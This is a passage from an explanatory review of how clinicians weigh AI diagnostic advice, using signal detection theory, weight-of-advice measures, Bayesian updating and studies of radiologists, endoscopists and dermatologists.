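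One argument for counting all wrong advice is that the patient receives the wrong diagnosis whether the clinician made the mistake first or accepted it from the AI. If a hospital keeps a clinician in the process to catch the AI's errors, any shared mistake is a failure of that safeguard. The advice may also contribute to a mistake the clinician had already made, because people sometimes notice their own errors on a second look, and an AI that agrees with them may discourage them from looking again. The narrower definition can't be used to measure this harm because it leaves out every trial in which the AI confirmed the first answer.

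The traditional definition also has practical advantages. It works in concurrent designs, and it uses all 20 pieces of wrong advice in the example instead of 10. It also gives readers who see the same images the same denominator, while under the narrower definition the denominator can differ between them.

The narrower definition is better for measuring whether advice misleads people, while the traditional one is better for measuring how many of the AI's errors people accept. If a paper reports how many trials ended in each of the eight outcomes, others can calculate the rates under both definitions.

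## Separating the ability to judge advice from the willingness to follow it

Suppose one reader switches to the AI's answer in a random 80% of disagreements and another in a random 30%. On average, the first has a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 20%, and the second has a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. The first reader's high RAIR comes entirely from a willingness to switch, though it could be mistaken for skill at recognising good advice.

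For both readers, RAIR and RSR add up to 100%. The total exceeds 100% only if a reader accepts correct advice more often than wrong advice. Signal detection theory uses the same comparison to give each reader separate scores for the ability to judge advice and the willingness to follow it.

### The threshold for switching

*Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* uses signal detection theory to describe how family doctors decide whether to refer patients for suspected cancer. Patients who need a referral usually give the doctor a stronger impression of need than those who don't, but the two groups overlap. The doctor refers a patient when the impression passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer unnecessary referrals, but also fewer necessary ones.

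*Beyond AI advice* applies the theory to AI advice. In each disagreement, the reader forms an impression of how likely the AI is to be right, and switches if that impression is strong enough. The two rates that describe this behaviour are already familiar:

**Hit rate** = share of correct advice that the reader accepts after a wrong first answer = RAIR

**False-alarm rate** = share of wrong advice that the reader accepts after a right first answer = 100% − RSR

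A "false alarm" here means accepting wrong advice, even if that advice was that the image is healthy. The two scores are:

**Discrimination:** d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

**Response bias:** c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reader can't tell correct from wrong advice. A positive c means the reader tends to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it.

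The reader who switches at random 80% of the time has a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.84. Reader A from the worked example, who accepted 10 of 20 corrections and 4 of 10 pieces of wrong advice, has a d′ of 0.25 and a c of 0.13. Reader B accepted no wrong advice, and z(0%) is minus infinity, so B's d′ would be infinite. A common correction adds half a trial to the number of acceptances and one trial to the total, which gives Reader B a d′ of about 2.2. Reader C's is about −2.5, because C followed wrong advice much more readily than correct advice.

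The same formulas give rough scores for three experiments described earlier, based on each group's average rates:

| | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, prediction only | 30% | 28% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, with highlighted words | 39% | 31% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Küper and colleagues, dermatologists | 10% | 15% | −0.25 | 1.16 |
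| *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, balanced AI | 55% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, unbalanced AI | 12% | 25% | −0.50 | 0.93 |

The dermatologists and the people who used the unbalanced AI were the most reluctant to switch. But reluctance lowers the acceptance of correct and wrong advice alike, so it can't explain why both groups accepted wrong advice more often than correct advice.

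Scores calculated from group averages tend to understate discrimination when readers differ in their willingness to switch. Suppose one reader accepts 90% of correct advice and 70% of wrong advice, while another accepts 30% and 10%. Each has a d′ of 0.76, but their average rates of 60% and 40% give a d′ of 0.51.

### Ten datasets, four of them medical

*Beyond AI advice* combined ten datasets, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, mainly to compare ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a second person breaks ties between the first person and the AI. The AI correctly disagreed with people's unaided answers in 21% of cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%. In these disagreements, people adopted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time.

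The hit rate is therefore 34% and the false-alarm rate 20%, so:

d′ = −0.41 − (−0.84) = 0.43

c = −½ × (−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63

switch fraction = (21 × 0.34 + 13 × 0.20) ÷ 34 = 0.29

People could tell correct advice from wrong advice to some extent, but they were reluctant to take either. On these figures, their switching would raise accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. Switching equally often but at random would raise it by 2.3 points, and always adopting the AI's answer would raise it by 8.

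These pooled rates are weak evidence about clinicians, who made only 30% of the decisions. The six non-medical datasets cover beer reviews, book reviews, fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos, news headlines and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again.

In the four medical datasets and those on deepfakes and re-arrest, the researchers observed directly whether people changed their answers. For the other four, they inferred acceptance by comparing people who received advice with a control group that had no AI. If people with advice agreed with the AI less often than the control group did on a case, the researchers set the acceptance rate for that case to zero. This raises the average because it removes negative estimates caused by chance but keeps positive ones. The rate was also zero for cases where the whole control group already agreed with the AI, which lowers the average.

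Two of the medical datasets are about skin lesions. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), dermatologists decided from a photograph whether to biopsy a lesion, then revised their answer after seeing advice. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), clinicians classified lesions as melanomas or harmless moles in separate phases without and with AI. The other two datasets come from the colonoscopy experiment described earlier, *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), which had separate sessions without and with AI.

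| Dataset | Readers | Cases | Accuracy of the AI | Initial disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* | 20 | 24 | 83% | 35% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 109 | 196 | 80% | 33% |
| Reverberi and colleagues, experts | 10 | 504 | 79% | 20% |
| Reverberi and colleagues, non-experts | 11 | 504 | 79% | 25% |

In the biopsy experiment, the AI's advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy from 67.6% to 74.0%. We can use this gain to estimate how much correct advice they accepted when they initially disagreed with the AI. The AI was about 16 points more accurate than the dermatologists, and they disagreed on 35% of cases. Disagreements in which the AI was right must therefore have made up about 25% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong about 10%. To gain 6.4 points, the dermatologists must have accepted at least a quarter of the correct advice. If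 they also accepted 20% of the wrong advice, as in the pooled data, they accepted about 33% of the correct advice, almost exactly the pooled rate.

The endoscopists seem to have followed the AI far more often, switching to its diagnosis in 69% of 1,524 disagreements by Reverberi and colleagues' count. That count excludes diagnoses marked as uncertain, which *Beyond AI advice* treats as wrong, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the pooled rate of 29%. Some of the changes may also be ordinary inconsistency between the two sessions.

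In a study by Reverberi and colleagues, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 3.48 times as high with AI advice as without it when the AI was right, and fell by a factor of 1.85 when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that the endoscopists could separate good advice from bad. This seems right, because wrong advice would probably have had the larger effect if endoscopists this accurate had switched their answers at random.

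The experts seemed worse than the non-experts at judging the advice. Correct advice multiplied the experts' odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.22 and the non-experts' by 3.65, while wrong advice divided the experts' odds by 2.2 and the non-experts' by 1.6.

### From acceptance rates to final accuracy

*Beyond AI advice* uses three terms to predict how often a reader with AI advice will be right:

final accuracy = (p_H × p_AI) + (p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − false-alarm rate)) + ((1 − p_H) × p_AI × hit rate)

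Here p_H is the reader's unaided accuracy and p_AI is the AI's accuracy. The first term covers cases where the reader and the AI are both initially right. The second covers cases where the reader is initially right, the AI is wrong and the reader rejects its advice. The third covers cases where the reader is initially wrong, the AI is right and the reader accepts its advice.

For reader A, who was right on 70% of images unaided and used an AI that was right on 80%, the equation gives 0.56 + 0.084 + 0.12, or 76.4%, compared with an actual accuracy of 76%. The two differ because the equation assumes that the reader and the AI make mistakes independently. With independent mistakes, A would have disagreed with the AI on 38 of the 100 images instead of 30. The error is larger for reader B, whose predicted accuracy is 87% and actual accuracy was 84%. Researchers who know the number of disagreements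 of each kind can use those counts instead of assuming independence.

The equation helps show what would improve the final answers. In the hotel-review dataset, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so people could have done much better by accepting more advice. In the book-review dataset, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and their response bias was already close to neutral, so to improve they needed to get much better at recognising which advice was correct.

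Reader A's results also look different when we compare them with other ways of handling the same 30 disagreements:

| How the reader handles the 30 disagreements | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never switches | 70% |
| Switches in 14, chosen at random | 74.7% on average |
| Switches in 14, as reader A did | 76% |
| Always switches | 80% |
| Makes the best possible 14 switches, as reader B did | 84% |
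| Switches only when the AI is right | 90% |

A's judgement of the advice added only 1.3 points over random switching, and A would have done better by accepting all the advice. Even this gain may be luck, because with so few disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for A's d′ runs from about −0.7 to 1.2.

How much advice a reader should accept depends on how well they can judge it. When this AI disagrees with the reader, it is right twice as often as it is wrong. A reader with A's d′ of 0.25 would do best by accepting more than 99% of its advice, which would give a final accuracy of about 80%. With a d′ of 1, a reader using the best threshold would accept 88% of correct advice and 58% of wrong advice, and accuracy would be about 82%. With a d′ of 2, accuracy could reach 86%. A hospital that simply tells its staff to be more sceptical could therefore make their diagnoses worse.

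### Splitting the lost accuracy in two

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker. This imaginary person sees the case, the human's first answer and the AI's advice, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always chooses the better bet. The framework has three benchmarks:

- The **baseline** is the better of two simple policies: always using the human's answer or always using the AI's.
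- The **rational benchmark** is what the ideal decision-maker would achieve.
- The **mis-reliant benchmark** is what the ideal decision-maker would achieve if they had to switch exactly as often as the real person did.

**Reliance loss** = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ (rational benchmark − baseline)

**Discrimination loss** = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual performance) ÷ (rational benchmark − baseline)

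Reliance loss is the performance lost by switching too much or too little overall, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by switching on the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by the gap between the rational benchmark and the baseline gives it as a share of what a person could gain by combining their own judgement and the AI's advice well.

If the ideal decision-maker always knew which answer was right, the rational benchmark for reader A's images would be 90%, the mis-reliant benchmark 84% and the baseline 80%. A would lose 6 points by switching too rarely and 8 by switching on the wrong images, giving a reliance loss of 0.6 and a discrimination loss of 0.8. The two losses add up to more than 1 because A's accuracy was below the baseline.

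That ideal is too demanding, since no one can always tell from an image who is right. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower estimates of the rational benchmark. For the upper estimate, they treat every outcome in the data as predictable. For the lower one, they group similar cases and assume the ideal decision-maker knows only which answer tends to be right in each group. They check the result on data they set aside, so that the groups do not just reflect chance patterns.

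Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments with laypeople. The first was Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, which is also in *Beyond AI advice*. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together than either can alone.

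In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that participants relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their accuracy much less than following it on the wrong questions. Lowering their general trust in the AI would not have solved this problem, because they needed help recognising when it was likely to be wrong.

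The third experiment compared a two-stage design with a concurrent one for predicting re-arrest. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall rate of following the AI closer to the ideal without making them better at judging individual predictions.

### The limits that agreement sets on accuracy

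*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* addresses concurrent designs, in which researchers know only how often the reader's final answer matches the AI's. In two-category tasks, this fraction limits the reader's accuracy to a range. Suppose the AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and the reader agrees with it on 7. If those are the 7 the AI got right, the reader's accuracy is 100%. If the reader agrees with all 3 wrong answers and only 4 of the correct ones, it is 40%.

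Readers A, B and C each had an agreement fraction of 84% with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Given only these two figures, their accuracy could have been anywhere from 64% to 96%. Reader C's was 64%. A reader can be more accurate than this AI only if they agree with it on more than 60% of cases, or more than 80% if the AI is right 90% of the time.

The paper also defines a quality score, Q, which places a reader's accuracy within the possible range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Reader A scores 0.38, B scores 0.63 and C scores 0. Q can differ between two system changes that improve accuracy equally. In one hypothetical example, the AI is right 70% of the time, and readers initially agree with it 50% of the time and are 50% accurate. One type of explanation lowers agreement to 30%, another raises it to 90%, and both raise accuracy to 60%. Q rises from 0.5 to 1 with the first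 explanation. It falls to 0 with the second, because readers who agree with this AI 90% of the time can't be less than 60% accurate.

This approach overstates how well readers judge advice, because it can't separate that ability from their own diagnostic skill. If a reader with 84% agreement couldn't tell when the AI was right, the paper's formula predicts an accuracy of 70.4%. Reader A's accuracy was 76%, but most of the difference comes from A's first answers, which already matched the AI's more often when the AI was right. Once we account for those answers, A does only 1.3 points better than random switching.

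The two frameworks also lead to different conclusions about whether reader A relies too much on the AI. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* defines over-reliance as an agreement fraction higher than the AI's accuracy, so A over-relies (84% against 80%). Guo and colleagues compare A's switch fraction of 47% with that of the ideal decision-maker. If the ideal decision-maker always knew who was right, its switch fraction would be 67%, so A under-relies by this comparison. The difference comes from the 10 images that A and the AI both got wrong at the start, which raise the agreement fraction but do not affect the switch fraction.

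### When the assumptions fail

The formula for d′ assumes that readers' impressions of correct and wrong advice vary by the same amount. This may not be true of AI advice, since some errors are obvious and others are almost impossible to spot. If the spreads differ, a reader's d′ changes with their willingness to switch, even when their ability to judge advice stays the same. Researchers can allow for this by asking readers to rate how likely the AI is to be right, because the ratings show how readers would behave at several thresholds. *Visual processing*, a study of perception, used ratings to calculate d_a, a version of d′ that does not assume equal spreads.

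The accuracy equation also assumes that readers never change an answer that matches the AI's. This assumption is less safe for experiments with separate sessions, such as the colonoscopy one.

The assumption that matters most in medicine is that all mistakes are equally serious. Suppose a dermatologist and an AI disagree about 30 moles. The AI says "malignant" for 15 and "benign" for the other 15, and is right on 10 in each group. The dermatologist considers a missed melanoma far worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so she accepts every "malignant" and rejects every "benign". She has accepted half of the correct advice and half of the wrong advice, so her d′ is 0. Yet she has caught all 15 melanomas, with 15 unnecessary biopsies.

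Reverberi and colleagues think something similar explains their experts' results. The experts were more willing than the non-experts to accept a wrong diagnosis of adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. With the AI, the experts caught more adenomas but did not get better at recognising harmless growths, while the non-experts improved at both. The experts may therefore have been cautious rather than poor at judging the advice.

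The framework of Guo and colleagues can treat some mistakes as worse than others, because researchers choose how many points to deduct for each kind. This requires deciding how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed melanoma. A simpler step is to calculate hit and false-alarm rates separately for "disease" and "no disease" advice, although this leaves even fewer trials for each rate.

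Researchers can also apply signal detection theory to the diagnosis itself to test whether advice changes how much evidence people require before they report a disease. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used the theory to compare an AI that recommends an answer with one designed to help people weigh hypotheses. The 290 participants performed equally well with both, but they required less evidence when the AI gave recommendations. Expertise did not prevent this effect.

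## How readers weigh AI advice against their first judgement

Suppose a dermatologist puts the chance that a mole is malignant at 30%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 45%. If researchers count anything below 50% as "benign", she has given the same answer twice and the advice seems to have had no effect. If they ask for a probability or a confidence rating, they can measure how much the advice changed her estimate or confidence.

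### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study advice use this measure:

**Weight of advice** = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

For the dermatologist, the weight is (45 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30), or 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

A second dermatologist starts at 45%, sees the same advice and ends at 55%. Her weight of advice is 10/35, or 0.29, almost the same as her colleague's, but her trial counts as a switch because she crossed the 50% line. The switch fraction therefore depends partly on how close readers' first estimates are to 50%.

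According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, though general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% on average. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows how to use such figures to work out how precise a person considers the advice. Someone who moves 30% of the way, a weight of 0.3, treats the advice as 0.3/0.7, or 43%, as precise as their own estimate. Someone with a weight of 0.5 treats the two as equally precise.

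Graded answers also show effects of AI advice that don't change the diagnosis. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, a study of lung nodules, radiologists revised their estimated probability of malignancy in 32 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI's output, but changed their follow-up advice in only 12. They raised the estimate in 24 of the 32 revisions. The radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings and changed only their confidence in another 14.6%, though a second look alone might explain some of these changes.

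### When the measure breaks down

If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight-of-advice formula divides by zero, so it can't measure how much more confident a reader becomes when the AI agrees exactly. If the two are close, small changes in the reader's estimate can produce large values. For example, a reader who starts at 79%, sees AI advice of 80% and ends at 85% has a weight of 6.

The weight is negative when a reader moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 when they move past it. Researchers often replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true size of the effect. They also discuss an alternative that always lies between 0 and 1:

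size of the revision ÷ (size of the revision + remaining distance from the advice)

This measure does not distinguish between moving towards the advice and moving away from it. If the first dermatologist had lowered her estimate from 30% to 20% after seeing the AI's 80%, she would score 10/(10 + 60), or 0.14, as if she had followed the advice slightly.

Researchers can avoid the division by using a regression to predict the final estimate from the first estimate and the advice. The two coefficients show how much each contributed. When Rosbach and colleagues did this for their 28 pathology experts, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's own, and its influence grew under time pressure. But ordinary inconsistency between the two sessions makes the first estimate look less influential than it was and probably exaggerates the AI's share.

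### What an ideal reader would do

Averaging two equally good, independent estimates is usually sensible for a quantity such as the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Probabilities of disease are different, because two pieces of evidence can justify more certainty than either alone. The standard for combining them is Bayesian updating, which converts the first estimate into odds and multiplies those odds by the strength of the new evidence.

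Suppose half of the moles in a study are malignant, so the starting odds of malignancy are 1 to 1. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, its estimate of 80% represents evidence favouring malignancy by 4 to 1. The dermatologist's first estimate of 30% is equivalent to odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by 4 gives 12 to 7, or 63%. Her final estimate of 45% was therefore too low, and the ideal weight of advice was 0.66.

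The ideal weight changes with the first estimate. If she had started at 70%, the same calculation would give odds of 28 to 3, or 90%, a weight of 2. If she had started at 80%, matching the AI, she should have ended at 94%, and the weight would be undefined. Researchers who cut off weights above 1 can therefore mistake a correct update for an overreaction.

All these calculations assume that the AI's evidence is new to the reader. If the AI and the dermatologist both responded to the same irregular border, multiplying the odds counts that border twice.

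### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists against this standard. The radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford, gave a probability for each possible abnormality, and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI, an academic system called CheXpert, also gave probabilities. The main analysis covers two broad categories, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

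The experiment had a factorial design, meaning the researchers varied two things independently. A radiologist could see the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

The researchers ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each condition, and never saw a patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. In the first version, radiologists had no earlier reading of the same patient to remember, while the other two can be used to compare the same radiologist's estimates for the same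 patient.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who had been unsure without the AI also did better with it, while those who had been confident that nothing was wrong did worse.

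To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayesian updating that allows for mistakes:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(first odds)

For an ideal reader, b and d both equal 1. The radiologists' values were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own judgement, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. With these values, the dermatologist in the earlier example would move from 30% to only about 40%, instead of 63%.

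Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists' decisions worse. A reader who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, so any decision she changes is one she should have changed. The second mistake, treating the AI's estimate as separate evidence when it comes from the same X-ray, can make decisions worse. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect.

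For example, suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it. A shadow on the X-ray raised the AI's estimate, and the radiologist has already noticed that shadow. If the AI usually gives 50% to X-rays with such a shadow, then 30% is reassuring, and she should lower her own estimate. A radiologist who overlooks that both estimates reflect the same shadow will raise hers, because 30% is above the 10% average.

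When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered them. Models that left out the second mistake could not reproduce this pattern and fitted the data much less well overall.

The evidence for these two errors is strong, but it depends on the reference standard. A panel of five chest specialists set that standard after seeing the clinical history, so the benefit of seeing the history may partly reflect radiologists and panel members drawing the same conclusions from the same notes. The results held under several other ways of setting the standard, including one that used only cases where the panel's judgement was clear.

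Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine AI advice with their own judgement better, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance. However, 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

### Endoscopists and the AI's hesitation

In Reverberi and colleagues' colonoscopy experiment, the 21 endoscopists were more likely to adopt the AI's diagnosis if they were unsure of their own or thought the AI's confidence was high. The researchers describe this behaviour as "Bayesian-like".

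The AI labelled each growth as the video played but did not give a confidence score. The label could change or disappear from one frame to the next, and endoscopists took a steadier label as a sign that the AI was more confident. In the second session, they rated the AI's confidence as well as their own.

| Confidence rating | Endoscopists' unaided accuracy, by their own confidence | Switch fraction, by their own confidence | AI's accuracy, by its perceived confidence | Switch fraction, by the AI's perceived confidence |
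|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64% | 70% | 67% | 28% |
| Low | 69% | 74% | 72% | 44% |
| High | 81% | 67% | 86% | 83% |
| Very high | 85% | 60% | 91% | 89% |

Accuracy rose with both the endoscopists' confidence in themselves and their ratings of the AI's apparent confidence, and the two ratings predicted accuracy about equally well. But the endoscopists' switching depended much more on their ratings of the AI. The switch fraction varied by 61 percentage points across those ratings and by only 14 across their ratings of themselves.

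The timing of the confidence ratings may have distorted this difference. The endoscopists had rated their own confidence at least two weeks earlier and may have felt differently by the second session. They rated the AI's confidence in the same session as their final diagnosis, so some may have rated the AI as confident because they had just agreed with it.

The accuracy results are less clear-cut than the researchers' claim that endoscopists with AI outperformed both endoscopists alone and the AI alone. The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% without the AI's diagnosis to 80.2% with it. The AI's accuracy was 79.3% if its uncertain outputs count as errors, as the endoscopists' uncertain answers did, and 84.5% if they are left out. The endoscopists always did the session with AI second, so practice may explain part of their improvement.

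### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they applied different standards. Reverberi and colleagues asked whether endoscopists gave more weight to the AI when it seemed more reliable. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much weight each piece of evidence deserved. A reader can give more weight to AI advice that seems more reliable and still give it too much or too little. If the endoscopists treated the AI's diagnosis as independent of what they had seen in the same video, the analysis by Reverberi and colleagues would not have revealed it.

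The form of the advice probably mattered too. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did worse when the AI gave intermediate probabilities, which are hard to interpret without knowing how common the condition is and what probabilities the AI usually gives similar images. When the colonoscopy AI was unsure, its label fluctuated or it gave no prediction, and the endoscopists mostly kept their own diagnosis. Their task was easier because they did not have to decide whether an estimate of, say, 30% was cause for concern.

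Simplifying AI advice doesn't guarantee that people will give it enough weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares the radiology results with an experiment in which the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a precise probability. In both experiments, people moved towards the advice but still gave weight to their own assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate.

Relying partly on their own judgement may also have hurt the endoscopists' accuracy less than the radiologists'. The endoscopists' unaided accuracy was close to the AI's, while most of the radiologists were less accurate than CheXpert. The same reluctance to follow an AI leads to more errors when the AI is much more accurate than the reader.

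### Whether to use the advice, and how much

An average weight of 0.3 can arise when everyone moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or when 30% of people adopt it completely and the rest ignore it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, by Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, examines this distinction.

In the main experiments, 436 laypeople judged paintings, photographs of cities, sarcastic comments or people's incomes. They answered on a slider running from certainty in one option to certainty in the other, then saw advice and could move the slider again. All the advice came from the averaged answers of earlier participants, but the researchers told some people it came from an AI and others it came from humans.

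Participants moved the slider by a noticeable amount in only 34% to 55% of trials. For three of the tasks, they changed their answers more often when they thought the advice came from an AI. For sarcasm, which they expected humans to judge better, they changed their answers more often when they thought the advice came from a human. Among those who changed their answers, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two sources.

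Vodrahalli and colleagues propose that people first decide whether to use advice (activation) and then how much to use it (integration). Beliefs about the advisor affect the first decision but not the second. The distinction is useful for analysis because a single average would hide the many people who did not change their answer at all after seeing the advice. But the data don't prove that people make two separate decisions, since someone might weigh all advice in the same way and not bother to move the slider for a small change of mind.

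The 37 dermatologists in the paper's biopsy experiment revised their first judgement in about 30% of trials, whichever source they believed the advice came from. About nine more years of practice lowered the odds of a revision by about 57%, but had no significant effect on the size of the revision.

The researchers report that people make larger changes in the second stage when the advice agrees with their first answer, but this conclusion needs care because of how they scored the changes. They recorded a change as positive if it increased certainty in the first answer and negative if it reduced that certainty. Advice that agrees will therefore produce higher values than advice that disagrees, even if both move people by the same distance.

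### What physicians think about as they decide

A weight of zero can mean that a reader never considered the advice, or examined it carefully and rejected it. To tell these two cases apart, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, asked 68 novices and 12 experienced physicians to think aloud while diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The novices were medical students and physicians with up to a year of clinical experience.

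Each physician diagnosed three patients from CT scans: one without AI advice, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. The cases with advice also included a table of lung measurements. The researchers wrote the advice but told the physicians it came from an AI with 90% accuracy.

In the main experiment, 47 novices saw the advice together with the other information. They were right 77% of the time without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 36 seemed, from what they said aloud, to have first formed a correct view, but only 24 gave a correct diagnosis. The researchers identified five patterns in how physicians reached their decisions.

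| Pattern | What the physician does | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Keeps a view that the AI shares, sometimes because the AI's advice shaped that view in the first place | Whether the view came from the scan or from the AI |
| Belief conformity | Sides with whichever seems more capable, themselves or the AI, without rechecking the data | Whether the favoured side is right |
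| Self-justification | Rechecks the data, but only to retrace their own reasoning | Whether their first view was right |
| System-justification | Looks for data that support the AI, or for a fault that would explain its answer | Whether they were right to accept or dismiss the advice |
| Active consideration | Checks both their own reasoning and the AI's advice against the data | Usually accurate |

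Some physicians found compromises that a yes-or-no measure would miss. One saw clear signs of COPD, noticed that the AI had ruled it out, and settled on emphysema. Emphysema is lung damage that is often part of COPD, so this diagnosis let him accept the AI's advice without calling the patient healthy. Another physician dismissed wrong advice in the mistaken belief that the software had displayed the image incorrectly, but still reached the right diagnosis.

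Physicians' confidence was a poor guide to how well they reasoned. Those who explained the advice away by blaming faults that did not exist were about as confident as those who considered both sides. Those who deferred to the AI were the least confident, and many wanted to ask a human expert.

A further 21 novices and eight of the experienced radiologists saw the advice only after forming a first view, as in a two-stage study. They were much more likely to ignore advice that contradicted them, and less likely to base their view on it. This fits Fogliato and colleagues' evidence from veterinary radiologists that giving a first answer makes people switch less. The novices' overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, although the groups were small.

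Experienced physicians ignored advice that contradicted them more often than novices did, even when the advice was correct. The study found no statistically significant advantage in accuracy for the experienced physicians, but it included only 12 of them and could have missed a real difference.

Jussupow and colleagues recommend active consideration, but their choice of cases favoured it. They used clear-cut cases in which the scan and the measurements always pointed to the right diagnosis, so anyone who rechecked them carefully had a good chance of catching the AI's error. A second check may not settle the diagnosis when the image is ambiguous. Thinking aloud may also change how people reason.

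### Confidence in the first answer

The more confident people are in their first answer, the less likely they are to give it up. Cohen and colleagues measured this with 27 people who solved visual puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, each additional point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone who would switch half the time at a confidence of 3 would switch about 37% of the time at 4 and 25% at 5. The analysis was exploratory and the task was not medical.

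Vodrahalli and colleagues found that both laypeople and dermatologists were less likely to respond to advice when they were more confident in their first answer. Each standard deviation increase in confidence multiplied the odds of responding by 0.56 among laypeople and 0.59 among dermatologists. Part of this effect may come from the slider, because someone who is already certain can't move it any further when the advice agrees.

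In the mammography study with residents, readers changed their BI-RADS category in 23.3% of readings where their initial confidence was lowest and 3.6% of those where it was highest. These percentages include readings where the resident already agreed with the AI, so part of the difference may arise because confident residents disagreed with the AI less often.

Researchers can tell how confidence affects the use of AI advice only if participants rate their confidence before they see the advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates relied on it more. The second result may mean only that following the AI made the experts more confident.

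Keeping a confident answer makes sense if confident answers are more likely to be right, as they were for the endoscopists. Cohen and colleagues' participants had less reason to be confident. They were right on 37% of the puzzles unaided, yet their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) used Agarwal and colleagues' data on radiologists to test whether this kind of self-knowledge predicts who benefits from AI. It measures calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and actual accuracy without AI. It calculates each radiologist's calibration from patients other than the one under analysis, to avoid using the same answers twice. Radiologists with a smaller gap gained more from the AI. Other research on the same experiment found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain.

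## How often clinicians change their answers, and with what result

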